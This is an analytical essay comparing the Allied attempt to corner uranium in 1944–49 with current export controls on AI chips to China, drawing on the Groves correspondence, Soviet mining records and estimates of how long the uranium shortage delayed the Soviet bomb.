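# Denying uranium for the atomic bomb and denying chips for AI: a comparison

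## The two attempts at denial and the argument that links them

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint body to buy up uranium around the world. They needed it for the American atomic bomb project and wanted to keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Since 2019 the United States and several of its allies have been trying to keep China from getting the advanced processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and the machines that make those processors.

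Both attempts are cases of denial, which means keeping a rival from getting an input it needs by buying it up, refusing to sell it or blocking others from selling it. The wartime allies tried to corner uranium, that is, to buy or contract for so much of it that others could not get enough. The present effort to deny chips relies on export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad. How relevant the outcome of 1949 is to chips depends partly on how uranium and chips are each produced.

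### From ore to bomb, from wafer to model

Miners dig uranium ore, and a mill separates the uranium from the other minerals, leaving a dry concentrate called yellowcake (National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, 2018). How much rock this takes depends on the ore grade, the share of the ore's weight that is the wanted metal or its oxide. Refiners then turn the concentrate into metal or a gas, but it is still natural uranium, and very little of it will serve as an explosive. In the April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945), who ran the American bomb project, wrote that the fissile isotope, uranium-235, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and that nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A tonne of natural uranium therefore holds about seven kilograms of the useful isotope, mixed evenly through it.

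Two routes lead from there to a bomb. One is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, in this case to a high level. The isotopes are chemically the same, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. The Americans pumped uranium gas through long series of porous membranes, set up a temperature difference across tall pipes, and bent streams of charged atoms in a magnetic field. They eventually fed the output of some of these plants into others.

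The other route is a reactor. Groves described a large block of graphite with tubes running through it and cylinders of uranium in the tubes. Uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons, the graphite slows the neutrons down, and some of them lodge in uranium-238 atoms, which turn into plutonium. After about three months the operators take the cylinders out and extract the plutonium chemically. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium, so a state using one can skip enrichment but still needs the ore. On either route, the last step is to build a weapon that brings a critical mass of the material together fast enough to explode properly.

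An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres. It starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Silicon is abundant, but turning a wafer into chips is hard. This is done in a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs, such as Taiwan's TSMC or China's SMIC. The foundry uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer, layer upon layer, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. A foundry without EUV can still build one fine layer from several coarser steps, a technique called multiple patterning. This takes longer, costs more and adds defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

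A finished processor becomes an AI chip in packaging, when a manufacturer places it beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that comes from three main firms and feeds the processor with data. Operators then use special communications links to join the chips into massive clusters, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. A data centre full of these clusters supplies compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. A developer uses compute for training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, and then uses more to run the trained model.

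The two chains differ here in an important way. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone with moderate expertise who obtains a trained model can use it without the compute needed to train it. They see no obvious nuclear parallel, since knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one.

The same paper nonetheless compares the two chains. Milling turns uranium ore into yellowcake, and enrichment turns yellowcake into reactor fuel or bomb material. Fabrication turns materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce a model. Sastry and colleagues call the match imperfect. One reason is that yellowcake is the material an enrichment plant processes, while a chip does the processing.

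### The Trust and its two aims

In June 1944, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to procure uranium and thorium, a related metal, outside their own governments' territories. The agreement built on their wartime pact to share atomic work. Groves chaired the Trust. The other members were an American financier, an American geologist, a former director of the Bank of England, a British Treasury official and a Canadian with long experience of mining. The Trust had $25 million to spend, half from each government. That was a small sum compared with the cost of the plants. By Groves's figures, the American project had spent about sixty times as much by the end of March 1945.

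The Trust's largest early deal was in the Belgian Congo, which had by far the richest known ore. The letter *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) sets out the terms. The Trust would buy ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. The American and British governments would also have first refusal on all uranium and thorium from the colony until the company completed that contract, and for ten years afterwards.

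A purchase like this served two distinct aims. One was to supply the Western programmes. Groves told the Secretary of War that the United States needed Congolese ore to avoid ending the war with North America's known deposits practically exhausted. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the Trust, assigned everything the Trust received for the two governments during the war to American weapons production, according to the State Department's 1946 *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

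Denial aimed to leave nothing for anyone else. Groves explained this aim to the same committee in December 1945, when the war was over and the supply argument had become somewhat less urgent. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, he said the Trust was trying to secure "exclusive control of all deposits and supplies" of raw materials. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, saw no alternative until other powers had given adequate assurances, and the committee approved.

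Two efforts discussed at that meeting seem aimed mainly at denial rather than supply. The Trust wanted complete control of Portugal's uranium, and Groves remarked that the deposits were large enough for whichever country held them to do extensive experimental work. In the Indian state of Travancore, which had thorium-bearing sands, mining had stopped altogether while British negotiators talked to the local government, whereas a buyer that only wanted thorium would presumably have kept the mines working.

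On supply the Trust did well enough, and nobody cites it as a warning on that score. Only the denial aim bears on chips.

Cornering also differs from export controls in that the seller gets paid. The company that sold the Congo ore insisted that its price be protected in gold. American law did not permit that, so the United States agreed to pay a 15% premium on its share instead. A chip company that cannot get an export licence loses a customer and receives no premium.

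### The chip controls to the end of 2024

The chip controls began with one company and grew step by step, with no equivalent of the agreement of June 1944. In 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence. MERICS counts 33 American firms among Huawei's 92 core suppliers at the time. That year the Dutch government, under American pressure, also began to withhold the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. In May 2020 the United States extended its rule on Huawei to foreign suppliers that used American technology, including most of the world's advanced foundries.

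The larger change came in October 2022, when the United States made a whole country the target. New rules required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, or the equipment for making advanced chips, to any customer in China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for the Chinese market that fell just inside the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department redrew the limits to cover those versions and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including others under American arms embargoes.

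Dutch and Japanese firms make much of the chipmaking equipment, so the American rules would have been much less effective without their governments' cooperation. Japan began requiring export licences for a range of chipmaking tools in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with licensing for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, one step below the EUV machines it was already withholding. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory, more tools and a new batch of Chinese firms to its controls. Later decisions have not all tightened the rules. In January 2026, for instance, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under strict conditions.

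### The argument from uranium to chips

Someone who knows the nuclear history and looks at this list may well expect it to end the same way. Set out step by step, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cornering uranium did not stop the Soviet bomb.
2. It failed because a determined state could find its own supply if it ignored cost.
3. Advanced chips are like uranium in this respect.
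4. So the denial of compute will erode.

Premise 1 is hardly disputed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Soviet-controlled mines first yielded enough ore for industrial-scale work in 1948, a year before the first Soviet atomic test.

Premise 2 is a bolder claim because it is about causes. The best early evidence for it comes from Groves (1945), who ran the policy. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, he judged that Russian raw materials were far inferior to the Trust's and would in all probability stay out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He offered this as reassurance, but a government under Stalin was largely able to disregard those costs. Other explanations are possible. Perhaps uranium was never very rare, and geologists had little reason to look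 for it before 1939. In that case, the policy failed more because people didn't know how much uranium there was than because of cost, and the comparison would depend on whether anything about making advanced chips is similarly undiscovered.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. The rival argument is that the premise is false, because advanced chips come from a few firms and a state can't prospect for them as it can for uranium. A state short of EUV machines has to reproduce what ASML and its suppliers know how to build. On this view, the chip industry has chokepoints, which are production steps with very few suppliers, no good substitute and a long replacement time. In support, Sastry and colleagues compare compute with the goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their export rules for nuclear goods and for goods with both civilian and nuclear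 uses. Each of the dual-use goods on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the compute supply chain have only one.

That is a real difference, but uranium supply also looked concentrated in 1945. In April of that year Groves knew of only three moderately substantial sources in the world, and by December he credited the Trust's group of nations with 97% of the output of the countries then producing. A count of present suppliers does not show how long a newcomer would take to become one, and the rival argument depends on that length of time. Factories are in one sense easier to acquire than ore, because a country can build one whatever its geology. But it needs skill, equipment and years of practice to do so, and people can reasonably disagree about how many years.

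### What would count as failure

"Did not stop", in premise 1, is compatible with quite different histories. Suppose that a rival would have reached its goal at some date without any denial, and compare that with the date at which it gets there in fact. Three grades of outcome are then possible:

- No effect: the two dates are the same, or too close to tell apart.
- Delay: the rival gets there, but later than it would have done.
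- Prevention: the rival does not get there within the period that the denying governments care about.

The Soviet test of 1949 shows that the Trust did not prevent a Soviet bomb. The test alone cannot show whether the Trust delayed the bomb or had no effect, because nobody could observe when the Soviet Union would have built one unhindered. Historians have to estimate that date from what the ore shortage held up. If it held up a good deal, premise 1 is still true, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that denial is futile.

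A further difficulty with chips is that the goal is a matter of degree. A bomb test is a single event, but a Chinese laboratory with half the compute of an American one can still train models, possibly good ones. To say that denial has delayed China, one has to choose an amount of compute or a level of model ability and ask when China reaches it. That threshold also moves, because American firms keep adding compute. A three-year delay to a first bomb ends once the bomb exists, while a steady three-year delay with chips would leave China permanently three years behind.

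Some supporters of controls would settle for that. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governing compute may affect when a capability becomes available, and to whom, more than whether it ever does, and that its value may lie in what a society does with the time gained. On that view, both sides can accept that the denial of compute will erode, and they disagree about how fast.

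## Why holding the known uranium mines did not give control of uranium

By the end of 1945 the Trust appeared to have nearly all the world's uranium. Groves reported this to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, in a letter of 3 December that summarized the Trust's investigation of the world's uranium and thorium. He could also draw on Murray Hill, a secret survey of the world's ore that he ran and that guided the Trust's purchases. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Trust and Murray Hill cost so much that the bomb project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, partly to avoid questions from Congress.

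The letter opens with the figure of 97%, and the corner looks almost complete. The figures after it are a good deal less comfortable.

### The letter of December 1945, figure by figure

The 97% covers only output from countries that already had working mines, chiefly the Belgian Congo and Canada. Groves also considered large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be developed commercially. The British Empire controlled 60% of these, all in South Africa, and the other 40% lay in Sweden, a neutral country outside the Trust. Finally, he looked ten years or more ahead, to large low-grade deposits that might be worth mining if cost were ignored. The Trust's countries had only 35% of these, in the United States and India, while Russia and Argentina had the other 65%.

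The Trust's share falls from 97% to 60% to 35% as the time horizon lengthens and higher costs become acceptable. The exact numbers should be treated with caution, because each is a share of a different set of deposits and Groves called them all rough approximations. They also leave out undiscovered ore, although he thought discoveries "not improbable" in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa.

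Groves told Patterson that there was "no possibility of acquiring one hundred per cent commercial and political control" of the world's uranium and thorium. The committee nevertheless reaffirmed its policy of exclusive control. The two positions were compatible because Russian ore was expected to be expensive. The State Department's minutes also record that the Soviet and Argentine deposits would need "a revolution in extraction technique". Groves added that he had no evidence of any high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union.

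The letter mixes up three quantities. A share of present output covers only the mines now working. A share of known deposits also covers ore that has been found but not dug, and it changes with how low a grade of ore one counts. The total in the ground also includes ore that nobody has looked for. A buyer can corner output by contract, and can corner known deposits if their owners are willing to sell. But the Soviet government was not going to sell its deposits, and nobody can sign a contract for undiscovered ore.

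Shares are also an awkward measure because a bomb programme needs a fixed amount of material. Groves assumed that an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. A rival with 3% of world output can still collect that much in a few years. Before the war, the old Czechoslovak mines produced only some 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year. Even at that rate, they would have filled a 100-ton stock in six to eight years without any new discoveries.

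The Trust planned to empty the rich deposits it could reach. Groves told the committee that he wanted high-grade ore mined as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. That makes sense for a buyer who fears losing access to a mine, since the United States would keep the ore it had stored even if the colony changed hands. But emptying the rich mines would not stop other countries from mining their own low-grade ore.

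Some of the bomb project's scientists had seen the difficulty six months earlier, without a survey. In *The "Franck Report"* (1945), a memorandum to the Secretary of War, they acknowledged that Western powers controlled the largest known deposits. But the Czechoslovak mines were outside Western control, and Russia was mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore, on its own territory. Although the scientists did not know how large the Russian deposits were, they thought it too unlikely that a country with a fifth of the world's land had no large reserves of uranium. They concluded that cornering the raw materials could not prevent an arms race.

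### How common uranium is

Land area was a crude but fairly safe guide to where uranium lay, because uranium is fairly common. The World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium* puts its average concentration in the continental crust at 2.8 parts per million, in the same range as tin, tungsten and molybdenum. The association represents the nuclear industry and has an interest in uranium looking plentiful. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has less of an interest, and its *Uranium* (2025) also places uranium among the more common elements in the crust.

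Uranium's average concentration of 2.8 parts per million is far too low to mine, but because of its chemistry, geological processes have concentrated it quite often. Its ions are large and highly charged and do not fit easily into common minerals such as feldspar and mica, according to MineralsUK's *Uranium* (2010). When magma cools, uranium therefore stays in the liquid until late and ends up in the last rock to solidify. Later, water containing oxygen dissolves some of the uranium and carries it away. Where that water meets surroundings that remove the oxygen, the uranium drops out of solution and accumulates over a very long time.

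Uranium ore can form in many kinds of rock, and USGS counts at least 15 types of uranium deposit. The host rocks also differ widely in age, and the World Nuclear Association infers from this that many regions are likely to have uranium ore of some quality, though it may be poor.

In *World uranium resources*, published in *Scientific American* in 1980, Princeton researchers estimated how much more uranium becomes available as miners accept poorer ore. They assumed that the uranium in the earth's crust follows a log-normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve when grade is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The deposits that companies had mined fitted the high-grade tail of that curve reasonably well. From the curve's slope, they estimated that a tenfold fall in grade increases recoverable uranium about 300-fold.

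That slope makes uranium hard to monopolize. If it holds between 1% and 0.1%, a power that owned every deposit above 1% uranium would own about a third of one per cent of the uranium in deposits above 0.1%. The Princeton researchers called their argument approximate, and they knew of no rigorous statistical reason to expect a log-normal curve. The argument also describes the crust in general, so a particular country could have less uranium than it suggests.

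Lieberman (1976), in *United States Uranium Resources*, was less optimistic about supply. He studied the record of past discoveries and concluded that little high-grade ore remained to be found in the United States, where three districts supplied about 98% of production. The two papers can be reconciled, because the Princeton curve also predicts that high-grade ore is scarce. A state cut off from the Congo's ore could not count on finding another deposit as rich, but it could reasonably expect to find ore of much lower grade.

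Much poorer ore was usable, as long as the uranium could be extracted from it. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Mining Overview* describes 0.1% uranium as a respectable grade in the first phase of uranium mining, up to the 1960s. Some mines now work at about 0.02%. At grades that low, rock is usable only if its uranium is in a mineral that dissolves easily. To extract the uranium, workers crush the ore, soak it in sulphuric acid or sodium carbonate, drain off the liquid and recover the uranium from it. The main industrial states already made both chemicals in large quantities by 1945. The committee may have been right that the very poorest Soviet deposits needed a revolution in technique, but ore of around 0.1% did not.

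### The 1945 picture against today's figures

Every two years, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publish a survey of uranium resources known as the Red Book. The latest edition, *Uranium 2024* (2025), counts 5.9 million tonnes of uranium that miners could recover for up to $130 a kilogram. Raising the limit to $260 increases the total by about a third, to 7.9 million tonnes, or roughly 80,000 times the working stock that Groves thought a project needed. Even this total excludes undiscovered deposits and known ones that would cost more to mine.

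The known distribution of uranium has changed a great deal since 1945. Australia, which Groves did not name in his letter, has 28% of the resources in the $130 class. Much of that was discovered fairly late. The IAEA Bulletin reported that Australia's assured resources grew more dramatically than any other country's in the 11 years from 1965. A single Australian site, Olympic Dam, where miners extract uranium along with copper, accounts for 17% of all the uranium identified in the Red Book. South Africa has 5% of the resources in the $130 class, while Sweden and Argentina, both prominent in the letter, have too little for the World Nuclear Association to list them separately in its table of the same resources.

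The letter is more accurate about the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine were Soviet territory in 1945, and together they have about 24% of the uranium in the $130 class. Groves was right that the Soviet Union had a lot of uranium for anyone prepared to pay for it. The World Nuclear Association estimates that the Soviet Union produced about 378,000 tonnes between 1945 and 1991, although the records are uncertain. The United States has produced almost exactly the same amount since 1945.

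Groves also underestimated North America's uranium. In April 1945 he worried about using up the continent's known deposits, but Canada and the United States have since mined about 958,000 tonnes between them. He underestimated it partly because there had been little prospecting before the war, and partly because geological theory was incomplete, as it remained for decades. According to the World Nuclear Association, even an estimate made in the mid-1970s would have missed the deposits that form along the boundary between younger rocks and much older ones, because geologists did not yet know that this type existed. In Canada's Athabasca Basin, where such deposits occur, surface exploration could find only a quarter of the uranium now known. Finding the rest required instruments that could probe deep underground.

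As in the 1945 letter, current figures show that cheap uranium is concentrated and expensive uranium is spread out. Only four countries report any uranium that miners could recover for under $40 a kilogram, and Kazakhstan has 75% of it. Its share drops to 14% when the ceiling is $130, and to 11% at $260. Output is concentrated too. Kazakhstan mined 39% of the world's uranium in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*, while Australia, which has twice Kazakhstan's resources, mined about 8%. Somebody trying to corner uranium today could sign up a handful of the largest producers and report a figure close to Groves's 97%, but would have much the same problem he did, because the more expensive uranium is spread more widely.

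### What poor ore costs

A state without rich ore has to mine more rock to get the same amount of uranium. The load usually given for the first Soviet production reactor is 150 tonnes of uranium metal. The richest Congo ore was about 65% uranium oxide, and uranium makes up about 85% of the oxide's weight, so the ore was about 55% uranium. At that grade, 150 tonnes of metal would require about 270 tonnes of ore (150 ÷ 0.55). At a grade of 0.1% uranium, it would require 150,000 tonnes (150 ÷ 0.001).

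The same arithmetic works for the other grades that the World Nuclear Association lists:

| Source | Uranium by weight | Rock needed for 150 tonnes of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Richest Congo ore | about 55% | 270 tonnes |
| Very high-grade ore (Canada today) | 20% | 750 tonnes |
| High-grade ore | 2% | 7,500 tonnes |
| Low-grade ore | 0.1% | 150,000 tonnes |
| Very low-grade ore (Namibia today) | 0.01% | 1.5 million tonnes |
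| Average continental crust | 0.00028% | 54 million tonnes |

All of these figures assume that no uranium is lost in mining, leaching or refining, so the real tonnages would be higher.

Replacing the best Congo ore with 0.1% ore therefore means digging more than 500 times as much. This would probably have been prohibitive for a private company in 1945, but a group of mines that raises 500 tonnes a day can produce 150,000 tonnes in 300 days, and any country with a coal industry moves many times that much every year. The extra work also ends at the mill, where the uranium is separated from the rock. After that, a tonne of concentrate from poor ore is about as useful as a tonne from rich ore, and the reactor and chemical plant need not be any bigger.

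The state can supply the miners, explosives, crushing machinery, acid and railway itself, so no foreign supplier can stop it by refusing. The obstacle is labour and money. At today's prices, using the Red Book's ceiling of $260 per kilogram, 150 tonnes of uranium would cost $39 million, which is less than 3% of what the American project had spent by March 1945, even without adjusting for inflation. Modern mines are much more efficient than those of 1945, so this is weak evidence of what Stalin's government had to pay. It does suggest that the ore was never likely to be the most expensive part of a bomb.

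Even a country with plenty of uranium ore needs years to put it to use. When the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later looked into American supplies, it found plenty of ore, but *Time* reported that the committee thought the military would need several years of lead time to get as many bombs as it considered necessary. Groves had allowed ten years or more before anyone worked the large low-grade deposits. That is about right for a commercial venture, since the World Nuclear Association says a mining company waits at least 10 to 15 years after it starts exploring for the money to come in. But some of that wait has little to do with geology. In *Sufficient uranium resources exist*, the NEA attributes the long lead times it expects for new mines largely to cautious investors and lengthy regulation, neither of which constrained the Soviet government much in 1945.

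### The case for the policy

Judging the Trust by the Red Book would be unfair because, as far as people knew in 1945, rich ore was scarce and most of it was in places where the United States and Britain could buy it. The Americans needed the ore anyway, so the Trust would have been worth its $25 million even if denial had achieved nothing.

Uranium was also the right material to go after. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American government study of the international control of atomic energy, explains that there can be no chain reaction without uranium. Thorium can yield an explosive too, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process. Absolute control of uranium would therefore have been an adequate safeguard as far as raw materials went. But the control would have had to be absolute, because any substantial leak of uranium, the report warned, would let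 a state exploit thorium as well.

An international body with inspectors in every country might have come close to that standard. *The "Franck Report"* dismissed cornering uranium because purchases cannot reach ore inside a rival's borders, but it was quite optimistic about international control. It suggested that an international board post agents at the mines and ration each country to less ore than it would need for large-scale separation of the bomb isotopes.

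The stronger defence of Groves is that he promised less than control. He expected the Trust to make uranium very expensive for Russia, and being shut out of the Congo almost certainly had that effect. Russia was rebuilding after the war, and every miner and railway wagon assigned to uranium was unavailable for other work. Diverting a rival's resources in this way has some value even if the rival decides to go ahead.

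Where he went wrong was in treating "very expensive" as if it were close to "unavailable".

A government that wanted the bomb badly enough could get uranium by using a lot of labour, and how long that took depended on how quickly it could find ore and put people to work digging it.

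## How the Soviet Union found its uranium and how long the shortage delayed it

Soviet miners dug up uranium for years when it was only a waste product of radium extraction. In 1899 a prospector looking for copper at Tiuia-Muiun, in what is now Kyrgyzstan, collected a rock sample that scientists later found to contain uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how a company opened a mine there in 1908 to extract radium, a product of uranium's decay that was then in great demand. Between 1923 and 1936 the Soviet state dug another 5,000 tonnes of ore from the site and extracted 17 to 20 grams of radium. Natural ore holds about three million parts of uranium for each part of radium, so those 5,000 tonnes must have contained at least 50 tonnes of uranium, slightly more than the first Soviet reactor later needed. The mine closed in 1936 after the miners hit groundwater.

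The other deposit worth mining was Taboshar, in northern Tajikistan. Soviet geologists found it in 1927 by tracing a highly radioactive specimen in a museum's rock collection to its origin. It remained the richest known source in the Soviet Union for decades, although its ore was poor.

At the end of 1940, Soviet scientists had 1.5 tonnes of uranium. Poor geology was only part of the reason for the shortage. The state had banned most private enterprise, so there were no prospectors, and scientists had to look for ore on top of their other work. They could not get money for mining until they found a practical use for uranium, and they needed more uranium to find one. This fits the suggestion that uranium seemed rare because few people had looked for it. But a large-scale search in 1943 and 1944, when the government wanted uranium, found nothing new.

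In December 1944 the secret police, the NKVD, took over the mines and began using prisoners to work them. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the Central Asian operation then had 565 workers and no roads or housing, and used donkeys and the occasional camel to carry ore down from the Pamir mountains. Chernyshev (2025), a Russian weapons scientist, reports that the whole country produced two tonnes of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and seven in 1945.

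Mellor also writes that in spring 1945 the NKVD counted only 430 tons of available ore. The figure probably does mean ore, not the uranium inside it. With 430 tons of uranium, the Soviet project could have filled its first reactor nine times over and would hardly have sent its physicists to search German warehouses. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) also notes that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the project, reported that his laboratory had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide available by May 1945. At the yields that the Central Asian mines achieved a few years later, 430 tons of ore would have given about 200 kilograms of uranium. The figure might instead be an estimate of uranium still in the ground, but either way the project did not have 430 tons of uranium ready to put in a reactor.

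### The American exports of 1943

The Soviet government had already tried to buy uranium abroad. In February 1943 its purchasing commission in Washington asked a New York broker for 220 pounds each of uranium oxide and uranium nitrate, and 25 pounds of uranium metal. The commission said the compounds were for military medicine and the metal was for hardening gun barrels.

Testimony in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950) suggests that the Soviet Union had little difficulty buying uranium in the United States. The American government had just restricted uranium, but the order applied to domestic industries such as glass and pottery and did not mention exports. One witness recalled that Soviet officials would put uranium near the end of a list of 30 or 40 ordinary chemicals, presumably hoping that nobody would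 check. The agency that ran American aid to wartime allies approved the sale, and 420 pounds of uranium compounds left Denver in March.

A second order, for 1,000 pounds, went through even though the American market had tightened. The Denver firm had withdrawn its offer, so the broker found a supplier that shipped the same compounds from Port Hope in Canada. In August the commission asked for another 10 to 15 tons, but the supplier replied that it could no longer quote a price for uranium.

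The two shipments totaled 1,420 pounds and contained roughly 420 kilograms of uranium, less than 1% of what the first Soviet reactor held. Oleynikov gives a smaller quantity. The August request mattered more because 15 tons of oxide would have supplied about a quarter of the reactor's uranium.

Accounts differ on what Groves did about the first sale. In the version Oleynikov quotes, he stepped in to let it go ahead, because a refusal would have hinted at the American project and he hoped to trace the cargo to a Soviet laboratory. Groves wrote in November 1946 that his office had tried to stop the shipment, gave up when it learned that the deal was already arranged, and then had uranium exports prohibited. By then he had an obvious reason to prefer this version. Either way, the amount that got through was trivial, and the controls blocked the order that might have mattered.

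### The German stocks

Germany was a far larger source. The Germans had brought uranium home from occupied Belgium, some of it mined in the Congo, so the Soviet Union obtained ore from the same colony whose output the Trust was buying.

Soviet physicists in NKVD uniforms reached Berlin on 3 May 1945. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went to Germany, when the Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. Oleynikov infers that work in Moscow nearly stopped for about two months. One group found almost 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide at a plant in Oranienburg, north of Berlin, even though American aircraft had bombed it heavily.

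Yuli Khariton, who later became the bomb's chief designer, and his colleague Isaak Kikoin went looking for more. At a former paint factory they found records showing that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of uranium, but not where it had gone. They had one of the company's managers arrested. After a night with military counterintelligence, he told them that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. There were about ten towns of that name in the Soviet zone, and the physicists visited nine without finding it. They found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in the last, Neustadt am Glewe, in barrels in a tannery's warehouse, next to the lead used for tanning.

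Kurchatov put the total haul at 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds. Chernyshev adds 35 tonnes of uranium metal and says the Soviet Union could extract 150 to 200 tonnes of metal from what it took. Shamberg mentions only about 100 tonnes of compounds, probably because he is describing a single find.

In April 1945, Allied forces removed another stock of uranium from Stassfurt, in a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet occupation. Published accounts disagree widely about its weight, possibly because some count ore and others count the uranium in it, so comparing it with the Soviet 300 tonnes would not tell us much. The removal shows that seizing a stock can keep it from a rival, but the uranium the Allies missed at Oranienburg and Neustadt was enough to fill the first Soviet reactor several times.

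### The mines after 1945

The Soviet Union also needed mines, because its captured uranium would run out. In May 1945 it set up a single organisation, Combine No. 6, to run uranium mining across Central Asia. By the end of 1947 the Combine could process 605 tonnes of ore a day. That year it milled 176,600 tonnes of ore and got 66 tonnes of uranium, less than 0.04% of the weight. A respectable grade at the time was 0.1%, so the Combine had to dig nearly three times as much rock for each tonne of uranium. By the beginning of 1950 it employed more than 18,000 people, and its output for 1949 works out at about 11 kilograms of uranium per worker.

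Eastern Europe produced much more. The Soviet government made agreements with East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland under which it helped to set up mines and took the ore. The deposits in Saxony and at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia were much richer than anything at home. Shamberg gives annual figures from Russian official histories, in tonnes of uranium:

| Year | Central Asia | Eastern Europe | Eastern Europe's share |
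|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 | – |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 | 76% |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 | 77% |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 | 83% |
| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

The East European shares are slightly too high, because they are based on uranium in ore, while the Central Asian figures count what was left after milling. Still, Chernyshev reaches a similar figure in a different way, writing that about 73% of the natural uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia.

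These figures complicate the second premise of the argument from uranium to chips, that a determined state could find its own supply if it ignored cost. The Soviet Union ignored cost and found uranium at home, but over the four years from 1947 about five sixths of its newly mined uranium came from countries that its army had occupied or that it dominated. The Trust could not have outbid the Soviet Union for that ore, because the Soviet Union controlled the land where it was mined.

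### How much time the shortage cost

The first experimental Soviet reactor, F-1, started on 25 December 1946 with about 46 tonnes of uranium. The first production reactor, known as "A", reached full power in June 1948 with 150 tonnes. The two together needed 196 tonnes. Adding up the sources gives a rough idea of when the project could have had that much, and when it would have had it if some of the sources had been missing:

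| Uranium obtained by the end of | All sources | Without the German stocks | Central Asia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 160–210 tonnes | 9 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| 1946 | 220–270 tonnes | 70 tonnes | 9 tonnes |
| 1947 | 490–540 tonnes | 340 tonnes | 75 tonnes |
| 1948 | 1,080–1,130 tonnes | 930 tonnes | 210 tonnes |

The totals leave out Central Asian output in 1946, which was probably small. They are also for uranium in ore and compounds, not finished reactor fuel, which came much later.

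With the German stocks, the project had enough uranium for F-1 in 1945 and for both reactors by some point in 1946. Without them, it would have reached those amounts about a year later, in the second half of 1946 and the second half of 1947.

That agrees with what Khariton remembered. According to Oleynikov, he said that Kurchatov believed the German uranium had saved the project one year. In Chernyshev's account, Kurchatov told Khariton that the find had brought the reactor forward by "several years". Both versions come from Kurchatov through Khariton, so they are not independent estimates. They may also answer different questions. In the summer of 1945, the alternative to the German oxide was domestic output of seven tonnes a year, which would have taken more than six years to fill F-1, and nobody yet knew how much uranium Saxony would produce.

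The captured uranium saved the Soviet project one year. Working out how long the shortage delayed the bomb means comparing the real project with a hypothetical one that had all the ore it needed from the start, and the answer depends on what else the project lacked.

Before August 1945 the Soviet project lacked nearly everything it needed. Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision to speed it up would hardly have helped, because there was no uranium. But Soviet metallurgists had also made their first ingot of pure uranium weighing more than a kilogram only in December 1944, and the Moscow factory that was to supply graphite for the F-1 reactor could not make it pure enough until August 1945. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. With unlimited ore and faster metallurgists, F-1 might have started soon after the graphite was ready, about 16 months before it did. But the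 metallurgists would probably have used up much of that time, since working out how to produce the metal took them from June to November 1946, even with the ore in hand and German specialists to help.

The Soviet Union originally planned to test a bomb in 1947 and did so two years late, but the uranium shortage caused only part of that delay. After 1946, other problems mattered more. The production reactor broke down repeatedly and stood idle from January to late March 1949. The plant that separated plutonium from the irradiated uranium delivered its first product in February 1949. Workers made the plutonium hemispheres for the bomb in August, and the test took place on August 29.

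Kurchatov had also tried to reduce the need for uranium. In December 1945 the government set up a second laboratory to develop reactors that used heavy water instead of graphite and needed 10 to 15 times less uranium. The laboratory's first experimental reactor was not ready until April 1949, too late to help with the bomb.

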